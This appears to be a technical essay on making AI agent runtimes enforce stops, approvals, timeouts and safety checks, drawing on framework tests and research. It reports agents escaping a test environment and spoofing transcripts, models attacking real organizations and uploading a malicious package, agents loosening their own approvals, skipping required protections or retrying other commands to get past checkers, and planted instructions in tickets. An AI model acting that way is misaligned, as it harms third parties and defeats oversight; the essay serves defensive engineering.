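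Summaries still drop rules when models are stronger and tasks are longer. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating on a software task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, because each summary builds on the last. This happened even though the instructions for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. However, the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

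Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries dropped 19% of the 269 user constraints. The summaries lost 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of the feature requirements. An agent can often recover a requirement from the code it has written, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the billing folder" may exist only in the conversation.

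The 19% loss is much lower than the average of 83% that Wang and colleagues measured for constraints dropped by summaries and other shortening methods. They used mostly smaller models and inserted the constraints into long conversations on other subjects, many of which had been joined together from separate conversations. The real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary coding work, but more than a third of the prohibitions in those sessions still disappeared.

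### Reloading rules from their source

The remedy is to keep the rules outside the text that gets summarized. In part of Chen's experiment, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the runtime sends unchanged with each request.

Card C3 extends this idea. After any number of summaries, the next request must contain the standing rules, copied from their source, and the person's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. It must also contain the facts the runtime has measured, such as which files have changed. All three clauses are tagged Tested, but two gaps remain, both tagged Believed. If the user clicks an option instead of typing an answer, the runtime may drop the decision, so a click on "Leave production alone" could disappear even though the same words would survive if typed. One huge pasted text can also use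 up the whole size limit.

Wang and colleagues preserve rules that exist only in conversation by having a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the runtime adds to every summary. In three test scenarios, the list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. Chen's version inserts the rule again after each compaction, which brought violations back to 0% using about 47 tokens.

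Restoring the rule's text doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions. If a rule concerns a specific tool, the runtime can enforce it directly. The runtime could have enforced Yue's instruction by blocking the delete tool until she approved, and summarizing the conversation could not have removed that block.

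### Changes that add up during a run

A runtime can also restart in an unsafe state even when it restores its settings perfectly. In the earlier example, an agent loosens a test, gives a new tool write access and then switches off the approval for that tool. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (October 2026) calls this pattern progressive envelope degradation, where the envelope is the set of tools and controls around the model. Each change may look minor, but together they weaken the checks and give the agent more power. If the runtime crashes after the third change and restores the latest settings, the agent resumes with the approval still switched off.

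The runtime can catch this by comparing the latest settings with those at the start of the run and asking a person about any that have become looser. For this it needs a record. The paper proposes recording five things: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, each important change during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. The entry for a change includes the old and new values, who requested it, its authorisation, how long it applied and any reversal. In an example informed by Claude Code's documentation and labelled version 2.0 (September 2025), the runtime produces none of the last three records by itself, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

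Such a record also helps after an accident. If an agent deletes a directory, an investigator needs to know whether the approval requirement was off or the agent got around it, because each problem needs a different fix.

An agent that can switch off an approval may also be able to leave the change out of the record. The paper therefore recommends an append-only log that the agent can't write to. Even a protected log can be incomplete or wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were spoofed in places. Agents had made the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran, though the investigation did not establish that any agent had altered earlier entries. A separate program should therefore regularly compare the record with the settings in force and report any difference to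 a person.

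## Do stop, reject and timeout really prevent further effects?

Stop, reject and timeout often don't prevent further effects, because pausing the agent loop doesn't necessarily stop the tools it has already started. A runtime can therefore let a forbidden action through even if it restores every refusal and stop order after a restart. For example, a user who presses Stop while an agent is e-mailing an invoice may see "cancelled" and later learn that the customer received the invoice.

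For these controls to work as users expect, four conditions have to hold:

1. While the runtime waits for a person's approval, nothing that depends on that approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never runs.
3. An action runs at most once, even if the runtime pauses and resumes.
4. After the runtime reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further side effect occurs.

In July 2026, the developer of SoundGate, a program that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead, tested six open-source agent frameworks against these conditions. The frameworks were LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, CrewAI 1.15.1, and the mid-2026 releases of LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

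Each test ran a small workflow with a fixed script in place of the model, so unpredictable model choices couldn't affect the result. The tools wrote to a log instead of sending real payments or e-mails. The developer defined each violation in advance, such as two log entries for one payment, and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action finishes after cancellation | Action finishes after a reported timeout |
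| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout late |

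The developer worked alone and built SoundGate to fix the failures he measured, so he had an incentive to define failure broadly. His definition matters most for approval pauses.

### Actions that run during an approval pause

Suppose an employee is leaving. One branch of a workflow asks a manager to approve closing the employee's account, while a parallel branch e-mails the whole team about the departure. The manager rejects the request because the employee has decided to stay, but the e-mail has already gone out.

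LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. In each step, it starts every action that is ready and waits for them all to finish before moving on. An approval request pauses only its own branch, so the other actions in the step finish before LangGraph returns control to the program that shows the request to the manager. Rejecting the request therefore can't prevent those actions, however quickly the manager responds.

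The developer checked this on 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same step as the request, but on other branches, ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions in later steps did not run, nor did the 363 actions after the request on its own branch. Approval therefore holds back the actions that depend on it. A builder who wants the e-mail to wait can place it after the approval, but the two branches then no longer run in parallel.

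The tests with real models used four models and three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. A consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count was 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. It happened every time a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one. However, the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The result confirms that parallel branches don't wait for an approval on another branch, but it doesn't show that LangGraph ignores an approval placed directly before an action.

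Models also combine such calls less often in ordinary work. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used to test the airline gates, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of calls that included a change needing approval, and none of these sets also included a harmless lookup. Claude always made its changes one at a time, while GPT-4o requested several changes together in 9 of its 52 sets. The gap therefore remains, but most of these tasks don't trigger it.

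Relying on that habit would be unwise. When a task called for two actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage models to request actions together. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

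LangGraph's maintainers know about a related fault, in which a node (one unit of a workflow) with two pending approval requests runs again after the person has answered only one. They have merged a partial fix and closed three similar bugs in January 2026, but the general issue was still open in July. The developer also found 13 user reports of these controls failing: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated actions and two about cancellation. None describes an action that took effect while the person was deciding, perhaps because users rarely notice when this happens.

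### Rejected actions that run anyway

Running an action after a person has rejected it is a clearer failure. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a way this can happen in LangChain, an agent framework from the makers of LangGraph. LangChain can request approval for all the tool calls in a model's reply at once. If the person rejects one, LangChain records the rejection only as a message in the conversation, and a router then selects the next step in the workflow.

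Middleware, which is code that a builder inserts into the loop, can skip the router and jump straight to running the tools. In four of six test workflows that took this shortcut, a call ran without valid approval. Three calls ran before anyone was asked, and one ran after the person's rejection arrived. Deep Agents, a LangChain package that uses the same kind of review, also ran a call after it was rejected.

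The remedy is to apply the person's answer where the call runs. Each call is then checked separately before it has an effect, no matter how many shortcuts a builder adds to the workflow.

Approvals can also get lost. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit with two parallel cancellation requests. In some runs, the person approved both, but the kit carried out only one. This is safer than running a rejected action, but could still be costly if the person assumes both bookings are cancelled.

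### Actions that run twice

Suppose one node of a LangGraph workflow charges a customer's card and then asks a manager whether to ship the order. When the manager answers, LangGraph reruns the node from the top, which charges the card again, even if the answer is no.

LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so it is a known part of the design. In the 1,000 random workflows, the node containing the approval request always ran again, but LangGraph didn't repeat actions in nodes that had already finished. The builder can therefore put the charge in its own node. The builder can also wrap it in a task, a unit of work whose result LangGraph saves. LangChain's *durable execution* recommended using tasks in August 2025 for any operation with side effects, because a resumed workflow then retrieves the saved result instead of repeating the operation.

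The November 2026 tests of LangChain's review supported that advice. When each tool call ran as its own task, resuming a coding job didn't repeat a configuration edit the agent had already made, and after approval the project passed all 390 of its tests. Another design repeated the edit whether the person approved or refused, and after approval the duplicate stopped the project from compiling.

Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK store finished results with the paused run so that finished work isn't repeated. LlamaIndex restores its record of completed steps. But according to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a step that was still running when the program saved its state starts again from the beginning, so its side effects must be safe to repeat. CrewAI 1.15.28 can replay a run from a chosen task, and *Airlock* notes that this reruns every later task.

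Saved results help only if the runtime writes them in the right order. LangGraph's strictest mode, "sync", saves progress before the next step starts, according to LangChain in May 2026. SoundGate's developer reported a gap in this protection, which is that LangGraph writes an action's result and the checkpoint that replaces the previous one at about the same time, without controlling which is saved first. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the action and another didn't.

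Several other developers reproduced the fault on different machines, and by July there were three proposed code changes that would make LangGraph save the result first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further with its fix for a LangGraph fault of this kind, which records each side effect and the checkpoint in a single transaction, so that after a crash either both are saved or neither is. The fix also puts the remaining writes in a fixed order.

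### Cancelled work that continues

All six frameworks let at least some actions finish after reporting a cancellation. The cause lies mostly in the programming languages underneath them.

An asynchronous Python function gives up control at points marked `await`, and a framework can cancel it there. A blocking function has no such points, so frameworks usually run it on a separate worker thread, which Python can't safely kill. When the user cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the cancellation succeeded, but the thread keeps running and can still send an e-mail, for example. Two tools that do the same job can therefore respond differently to Stop if one is asynchronous and the other is blocking. JavaScript can't interrupt even an asynchronous operation from outside, so LangGraph.js acknowledges the cancellation but the action still finishes.

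Newer versions still have this problem. According to *Airlock*, version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools at their next `await` and doesn't stop synchronous ones. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations. Stopping is even less reliable when the work runs on someone else's machine. MCP's July 2026 specification allows a tool server to ignore a cancellation, and A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks, so an operator with 50 running tasks has to list them and cancel each one.

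Timeouts fail for the same reason. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout for a whole run, so the tests imposed one from outside, and the action still finished after it expired. CrewAI waits for the overdue action to finish before reporting the timeout, so nothing happens after the report, but the deadline doesn't stop the action. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a synchronous tool. This is inconvenient for builders, but it keeps their agents from depending on a limit that wouldn't work.

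### What has to stop

Under card S2 in Joshi's catalogue, once the runtime accepts a stop, it may not start another tool or send a new request to the model. It must withdraw any open approval request, because a late click on "Allow" could otherwise run the step. Helper agents must also stop and report who stopped them. Joshi tags all of these rules "Tested".

To meet these rules, he recommends that the runtime check for a stop before every tool call and every model request, because if it checks only once per step, a tool can start between the check and the end of the step. He also recommends that the runtime kill a running tool's whole process group. One of his stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he found no cause, so a rare timing fault may remain even in the rules that passed.

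Two further rules are Open. The runtime must later give the model only true information, and it must exit with the correct code after running its closing hooks. Joshi's own runtime breaks both rules when it runs a single job from the command line. In all three attempts, he pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command and the runtime immediately recorded "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. After about 30 seconds the runtime exited with code 0, which normally means success.

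### What Temporal fixes

An alternative is to build agents on a system designed for long-running work, such as the widely used Temporal. Temporal records the result of every activity, its term for a unit of work with side effects, and after a crash it replays this history to determine where to continue.

SoundGate's developer ran the same kinds of test on Temporal server 1.31.2, which passed the test for repeated actions. When he shut down the worker program during an approval pause and forced a new one to replay the whole history, the earlier activity still took effect only once.

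The other problems remained. A parallel activity ran while the workflow waited for approval. Temporal's documentation never implies that such an activity would wait. One blocking activity finished after it was cancelled, and another finished after its deadline. Temporal delivers cancellations through heartbeats, the regular signals an activity sends to show it is still working. When the developer added heartbeats to the cancelled activity, it stopped without causing a side effect. Moving an agent to Temporal therefore solves double execution for recorded activities, but builders still have to make activities wait for approval and write tools that can stop.

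### Checking each action just before it happens

While an approval is pending, a framework that runs actions in parallel can make every action with side effects wait, let the other actions run, or check each action just before it takes effect. Making them wait loses much of the benefit of running actions in parallel. All five frameworks with approvals let the other actions run.

SoundGate makes this last check from a separate process. A small wrapper around each tool submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate releases it. Each submission includes an identifier for the run and an idempotency key for the action. The gate applies these rules in order:

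```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if the run was cancelled:             refuse
    if this action was released before:   refuse as a duplicate
    if this action was rejected before:   refuse
    if needs_approval:                    hold until someone decides
    otherwise:                            release
```

Suppose an agent submits a refund that needs approval. The gate holds it while other branches continue to read data. If the manager rejects the refund and the resumed agent submits it again, the gate refuses it. If the user instead cancels the run while a tool is still running on a worker thread, the gate also refuses a refund that the tool submits later.

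In the 1,200 runs with real models, no consequential action got through during the pause when the gate was in place. The gate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a small τ-bench test, adding about a millisecond to each.

The gate can't recall an action it has already released. If the user presses Stop just after the gate releases a payment, the payment may still go through after the runtime reports that it has stopped. The gate closes most of the gap in the fourth condition, but for its report to be accurate, the runtime would still have to list the released actions whose results it hasn't received.

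Stop, reject and timeout prevent further effects only if every side effect passes through the gate. The Python wrapper takes only 22 lines, but someone has to find every tool that needs it, and any tool they miss acts unchecked. On Linux, a builder can block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate. A missed tool then fails with an error, which people are more likely to notice than a missing check. Changes to local files need a separate restriction.

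### When the gate itself fails

The wrapper has to fail closed, so an outage of the gate stops every side effect the gate controls. The gate's decisions must also persist across restarts, or it could release a payment twice. In its durable mode, the gate writes each release, rejection and cancellation to a log and flushes the entry to disk before responding to the tool.

Like Joshi's runtime, the gate skips the last log entry if a crash has damaged it. This is safe here because no tool has received an answer based on that entry. An unreadable earlier entry could be a release or a cancellation, so the gate does not start until an operator repairs the log. No controlled action can run in the meantime.

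The log prevents a second release, but it doesn't guarantee that the first one had any effect. If the gate records a payment as released and the tool crashes before contacting the bank, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate and the supplier won't get paid. The runtime still has to check with the bank, as in the earlier payment crash example.

SoundGate's developer also proved mathematically that the gate's core rules prevent double releases and releases after a rejection or cancellation. The proofs cover a model of those rules, not the deployed program. He ran 12 million random operations through both and found no differences. A separate tool checked the deployed code under every possible ordering of two threads in three small scenarios. This is good evidence for the core, but it doesn't cover the wrappers, the network connection or the operating system.

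The work found two bugs that his ordinary tests had missed. In one, a tool could resubmit a held action, mark it as needing no approval, and get it released.

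## What should the agent be told about a failure, and does telling it suffice?

After a failure, an agent needs to know whether its action took effect, what went wrong and what it may still do. A clear message prevents pointless retries and often helps the agent finish the job by permitted means. But a message alone doesn't keep the agent from doing harm. In two sets of experiments, agents often carried on despite an accurate warning.

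### Who gets the message

A runtime can report a failure in three ways. It can return an error as the result of the tool call, so the model receives the error in place of the tool's output. It can add a message to the conversation, which the model receives with the next request. Or it can show the user a notice and send the model nothing.

Claude Code uses all three, according to Anthropic's undated hooks reference, which covers versions up to at least 2.1.319:

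| Event | Who gets the message |
| --- | --- |
| The command checker refuses a command with exit code 2 | The model, as the tool's error |
| The checker crashes and the command goes ahead | The user, as a "hook error" notice in the transcript |
| The checker crashes with `onFailure` set to "block" | The model, as the tool's error |
| A hook blocks the user's prompt | The user |
| A hook returns text in the field `additionalContext` | The model, as a reminder that doesn't appear in the chat |
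| A hook that answers permission requests exits with code 2 and no decision | Nobody, because Claude Code discards the text |

When a checker crashes and the command runs anyway, the model's context contains no sign of the crash. The agent sees `rm -rf /tmp/build` succeed, and if its instructions mention a checker, it may infer that the checker approved the command.

A hook can also report a problem after a tool has run. If the formatter exits with code 2 after an edit, the model receives the formatter's error text, but the edit is already in the file. The error text should make clear that the edit was applied, because the model may otherwise treat it as failed and repeat it.

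Anthropic advises phrasing added context as facts, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that looks like a command from the system can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions, and Claude then shows the text to the user instead of using it. So "The command checker is not running" is likely to work better than "SYSTEM: stop all shell commands". The model may also miss part of a long message, because Claude Code saves text above 10,000 characters to a file and gives the model a short preview, without an instruction to read the rest.

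Messages that hooks add during a session can also become outdated. When a user resumes the session, Claude Code replays the saved text instead of running those hooks again, so a note about whether the checker works could be wrong if the checker has since been fixed or broken. Hooks registered for the start of a session do run again, so an author can use one to report the checker's current state.

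### Errors from tool servers

Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can report errors in two ways. MCP's *Errors* explains that, in version 2 of the TypeScript SDK, a tool error is an ordinary reply marked `isError: true`, which the model reads and can recover from. A protocol error means the request itself failed, and it never reaches the model.

If an agent tries to book a flight for a past date and the server returns a protocol error, the model gets no indication that the date was the problem. SEP-1303, a Model Context Protocol proposal, would therefore have servers report all invalid arguments as tool errors and keep protocol errors for unknown tools and server faults. This fits the design in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which makes tools "model-controlled", because a model that chooses the arguments needs to be told when they are wrong.

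Every call needs exactly one result, so when a call ends in a protocol error, the runtime has to write the result for the model itself. The wording depends on when the fault occurred. If the request never left the runtime, "the tool did not run" is true. If the connection dropped after the server received the request, the runtime can't determine whether the tool ran.

When a guard on an MCP server serves as a Claude Code hook, it has to return a refusal as a normal, successful result. If it sets `isError` instead, Claude Code treats this as a failure of the hook and lets the call continue to the other permission checks.

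### Four messages that call for different responses

An agent should respond differently to a refusal, a broken checker, a failed tool and an unknown outcome, so the runtime has to report which one occurred.

| Message | Did the action take effect? | Should the agent retry? | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused by policy | No | No, because the answer will be the same | Find a permitted way to do the task, or ask |
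| Checker unavailable | No | Only once the checker is back | Do other work, or ask |
| Tool failed | Perhaps in part | If repeating the call is harmless and the fault may have passed | Read the error and correct the call |
| Outcome unknown | Possibly | Only after checking | Look at the current state first |

An agent that confuses a refusal, a tool failure and an unknown outcome makes predictable mistakes. If it mistakes a broken checker for a refusal, it may abandon a legitimate task. If it mistakes a refusal for a tool failure, it will probably try another tool. And if it reads "failed" when the outcome is unknown, it may pay the same invoice twice.

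Claude Code's auto mode separates the first two cases. If the classifier returned no verdict, the rejection message also indicates whether the model should retry later or move on. The documented error for a hook with `onFailure` set to "block" is less helpful. It states that the hook failed and that Claude Code blocked the call because of the setting, then includes the script's error output, but it doesn't indicate what the model may do next.

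For the command checker with a missing script, a runtime could return this as the result of the blocked call:

```
NOT RUN: rm -rf /tmp/build
The command checker could not start, so the runtime blocked this command.
The checker has not judged the command.
The runtime already tried the checker twice. Do not repeat the command,
and do not delete the directory in another way.
Still allowed: reading and searching files, and "git status".
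If the task needs this deletion, ask the user. Otherwise continue with
the other steps and report this one as not done.
```

The first two lines follow Joshi's rule that a refusal must name its source and state that the action did not happen. The third keeps the agent from concluding that the user has forbidden the deletion. The instruction not to delete the directory another way matters because agents often get around a restriction by using a different tool, sometimes without treating it as a restriction.

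The runtime has to generate the line about permitted actions from its current settings. If the line is hard-coded and someone later removes `git status` from the permitted list, the message will lead the agent to try a command that is now blocked. A "not run" report can also be wrong, because some runtimes start reading files before the model has finished its reply. If a safety filter then stops the reply, the runtime may report "not run" for a file it has already read. Joshi's card F5 requires the runtime to tell the model which calls did run, and his own runtime passed that test.

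### Keeping the prompt true

Before anything fails, the runtime has told the model about its tools, sandbox, network access and who will review its work. The model uses that description to interpret later errors, so Joshi's card C1 requires every factual claim in the prompt to be true for the session that receives it.

In one of his examples, the prompt describes the session as "not a sandbox", but a tool's description states that commands run in one. When the sandbox blocks a write, the model receives the error "operation not permitted" and treats it as a fault in the machine. It may then start changing file permissions to repair the fault. In another example, according to the prompt, a reviewer will merge the agent's work, but nothing in that session does so. The agent might leave in a doubtful change, expecting the reviewer to catch it.

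Copying such sentences from another prompt is easy, but they will be false wherever the settings differ. A builder can instead include each sentence only when the session's settings make it true. Joshi tags the rule Open because his own prompt told the model to use two tools missing from its tool list. Both could load on demand, but he didn't check whether the model could load them. He has planned an automatic test that searches the finished prompt for contradictory claims and missing tools, but hasn't run it.

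A true claim in the prompt can also become false during a session. "A checker reviews every shell command" is accurate until someone deletes the checker's script. Editing the prompt is expensive with providers that reuse their earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a request, because a change near the start makes them process and bill the whole conversation again. The runtime can instead append a reminder of what has changed. But the model then learns of the change one message late and may already have requested another command, so the runtime has to block that command itself.

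Careful wording avoids some of these corrections. The statement "The runtime blocks shell commands it can't check" stays true during an outage, provided the checker fails closed.

### A false statement about internet access

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show what can happen when a prompt is wrong about the environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines to find hidden text.

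Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left internet access open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

Because of the false statement, the models could assume that any real system they reached was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then reasoned that the environment was staged, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

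In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and their behaviour as reckless. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

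Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. A third model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

True information therefore helped some models more than others. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. A runtime can easily do the same for ordinary work by listing the folders and servers a task covers, but this still relies on the model to respect the list. Anthropic also believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, and isolation works regardless of what the model concludes about its surroundings.

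### Telling an agent that a monitor is down

If a check breaks during a session, the builder must decide whether to tell the agent. An agent that knows the command checker is down can stop repeating a blocked command, do the parts of the task that need no shell, and ask the user before taking a risk. If the prompt described the checker as active, telling the agent also corrects a false claim. But an agent might be less careful if it knows a check is missing.

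When a checker fails, the effect of telling the agent depends on how the runtime responds. If the runtime blocks every command the checker covers, telling the agent has almost no downside, because it will discover the block on its next attempt anyway and knowing the reason doesn't let it do anything more. If the runtime lets the commands through, the rule the checker enforced holds only as long as the agent chooses to follow it. A message may improve the odds that it does, but blocking the commands is the better remedy.

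When the logger fails, by contrast, the runtime can alert the user without telling the agent. The agent's permissions are the same with or without a log, so there is little it could usefully do with the information. If the work must not continue without a record, the runtime should pause the run. It still must not tell the agent that the log is working, and a prompt that never mentions the log will stay accurate whether or not the logger fails.

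### Warnings about wrong results

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compared warning an agent with taking the decision away from it. The agents used a local web service to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the service returned a normal-looking reply with a wrong number, for example because it had ignored one condition. Repeating the request produced the same number.

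The paper's system, SilentGuard, catches many of these faults with arithmetic. Suppose the agent asks for human liver samples and gets 120. The runtime then asks for human samples that are not from the liver, and for all human samples, and gets 120 both times. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they don't, so the service can't have applied the conditions correctly.

The experiment tested seven open-weight models and three versions of GPT-5.6, with these shares of wrong answers in the faulty runs:

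| What the runtime did | Open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned the agent and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol but barely helped the open models. Their stated confidence did fall, from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number.

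In another part of the experiment, a separate model judged each result and could see the outcome of the arithmetic check. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. This part isolates the effect of enforcement more cleanly, because only the use of the model's verdict changed. When the runtime passed the verdict to the agent as advice, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs, and 71.2% of all answers in the faulty runs were wrong. When the runtime blocked the flagged counts instead, 6.1% of all answers in the faulty runs were wrong.

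Blocking worked only because the arithmetic check gave the judge evidence. Without the check, 70.8% of answers were wrong even when the runtime enforced the judge's verdict, because the judge had no basis for rejecting a plausible number.

Telling models they could answer "cannot be determined" helped far more than the warning alone, which is a good reason to include permitted next steps in an error message. But this was unreliable, as the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across the open models, and Luna gave a wrong count almost half the time.

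Agents also searched for ways past the check. In one variant, the runtime left the failed count visible but accepted only a count that had passed the check. The open models still gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time, and the GPT-5.6 models between 31.5% and 36.1% of the time. About half of the open models' errors came from agents that tried other queries until one passed. An agent might get past the command checker in the same way, by trying `rm -r -f` after the checker refuses `rm -rf`.

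SilentGuard lowers error rates by withholding answers, not by finding the right ones. In the faulty runs, it reduced the open models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, agents using it would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. It also misses faults that keep the arithmetic consistent. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

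The GPT-5.6 results call for more caution than the others. The researchers added these tests after the planned experiments and ran them on a company's internal platform, so outsiders can't inspect the logs. The 77.4% is also not an estimate of how often agents ignore safety warnings, because a wrong count is a much milder failure than a dangerous command.

### Recovering by an unsafe route

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of skipped safety steps, comes closer to that question. It considers an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it has authorisation, and then upload the report. If the scanner is down, the agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the report without a scan, using a different tool. The user gets the upload in both cases, but only the first is safe.

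The researchers tested seven models on 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as a backup before an edit. A third of the 756 runs had no faults, a third had random faults, and a third had faults aimed at the service that provided the protection. The researchers examined the actual files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

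After a fault in the protective service, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. After random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 runs, partly because those faults hit the protective service less often. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so someone who checked only the finished work would have missed the problem.

Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of the 251 runs with no fault, so a written requirement was unreliable even when everything worked. When the protective service had faults, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini never used it in 25 of 36. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

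A follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs tested whether the wording of the failure mattered. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported "failed", 44 of 143 when it reported "incomplete", and 48 of 142 when it reported "unknown". The order of the three wordings was not consistent across models. Distinguishing these states did little to keep the protection in place here, though it can still help an agent decide whether to retry.

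Stronger evidence wasn't always enough either. In 68 runs, a verification tool returned a genuine negative result and the agent still planned the unprotected action. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, which checks the requirement just before each sensitive action, whatever steps the agent took before it. A scan counts only for the exact contents of the scanned file, so editing the file afterwards invalidates the scan. A copy made with any tool counts as a backup, but only if it was made before the edit. The agent can therefore replace a broken tool but must still meet the requirement.

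In a test of 864 runs, a third of the agents had no such check, a third were blocked with a generic message, and a third met the same block but were told how to satisfy the requirement. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without the check. A check that covers every sensitive tool should produce that result by design, so the result confirms that the check worked in these tasks but isn't evidence about tools it doesn't cover.

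The block kept the agents' actions safe, and the guidance let them finish more of the work. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with the generic message and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The gain for GPT-4o mini could be noise, and the other two models had less to gain or improved less. Both groups had the same tools, so the difference came from the message.

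### Flags that nobody acts on

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, puts the difference between warning and blocking into a formula. Let p_d be the chance that a check flags an attack, and p_e the chance that the runtime stops after a flag. An attack fails only if both happen, so the share of successful attacks is at least

1 − p_d × p_e

If a check flags 90% of attacks but the runtime never acts on a flag (p_e = 0), every attack gets through, and raising the detection rate to 99% doesn't change that. If the runtime always stops after a flag, the 90% check lets through only 10% of attacks.

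To test this, Wang inserted a malicious step into an agent's plan and put it back whenever the agent made a new plan. The agent's own model reviewed the plan in both versions of the test. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the program only logged the reviewer's flags, and 10.8% of the time when it ended the run on any flag. Ending runs this way also stopped about 1.6% of harmless tasks.

The result convincingly shows that attacks succeed less often when the program acts on flags, but the measured rates don't fit the formula. The formula predicts that nearly all attacks should succeed when the program ignores flags, and at least 29% when it acts on them. The measured rates were 48.3% and 10.8%, yet Wang counts both as confirmation. Many attacks probably fail for reasons unrelated to the flags. If only 48.3% of unstopped attacks succeed, the predicted rate with enforcement becomes 0.483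 × 0.29, or about 14%, which is within the measured range of 7% to 15%.

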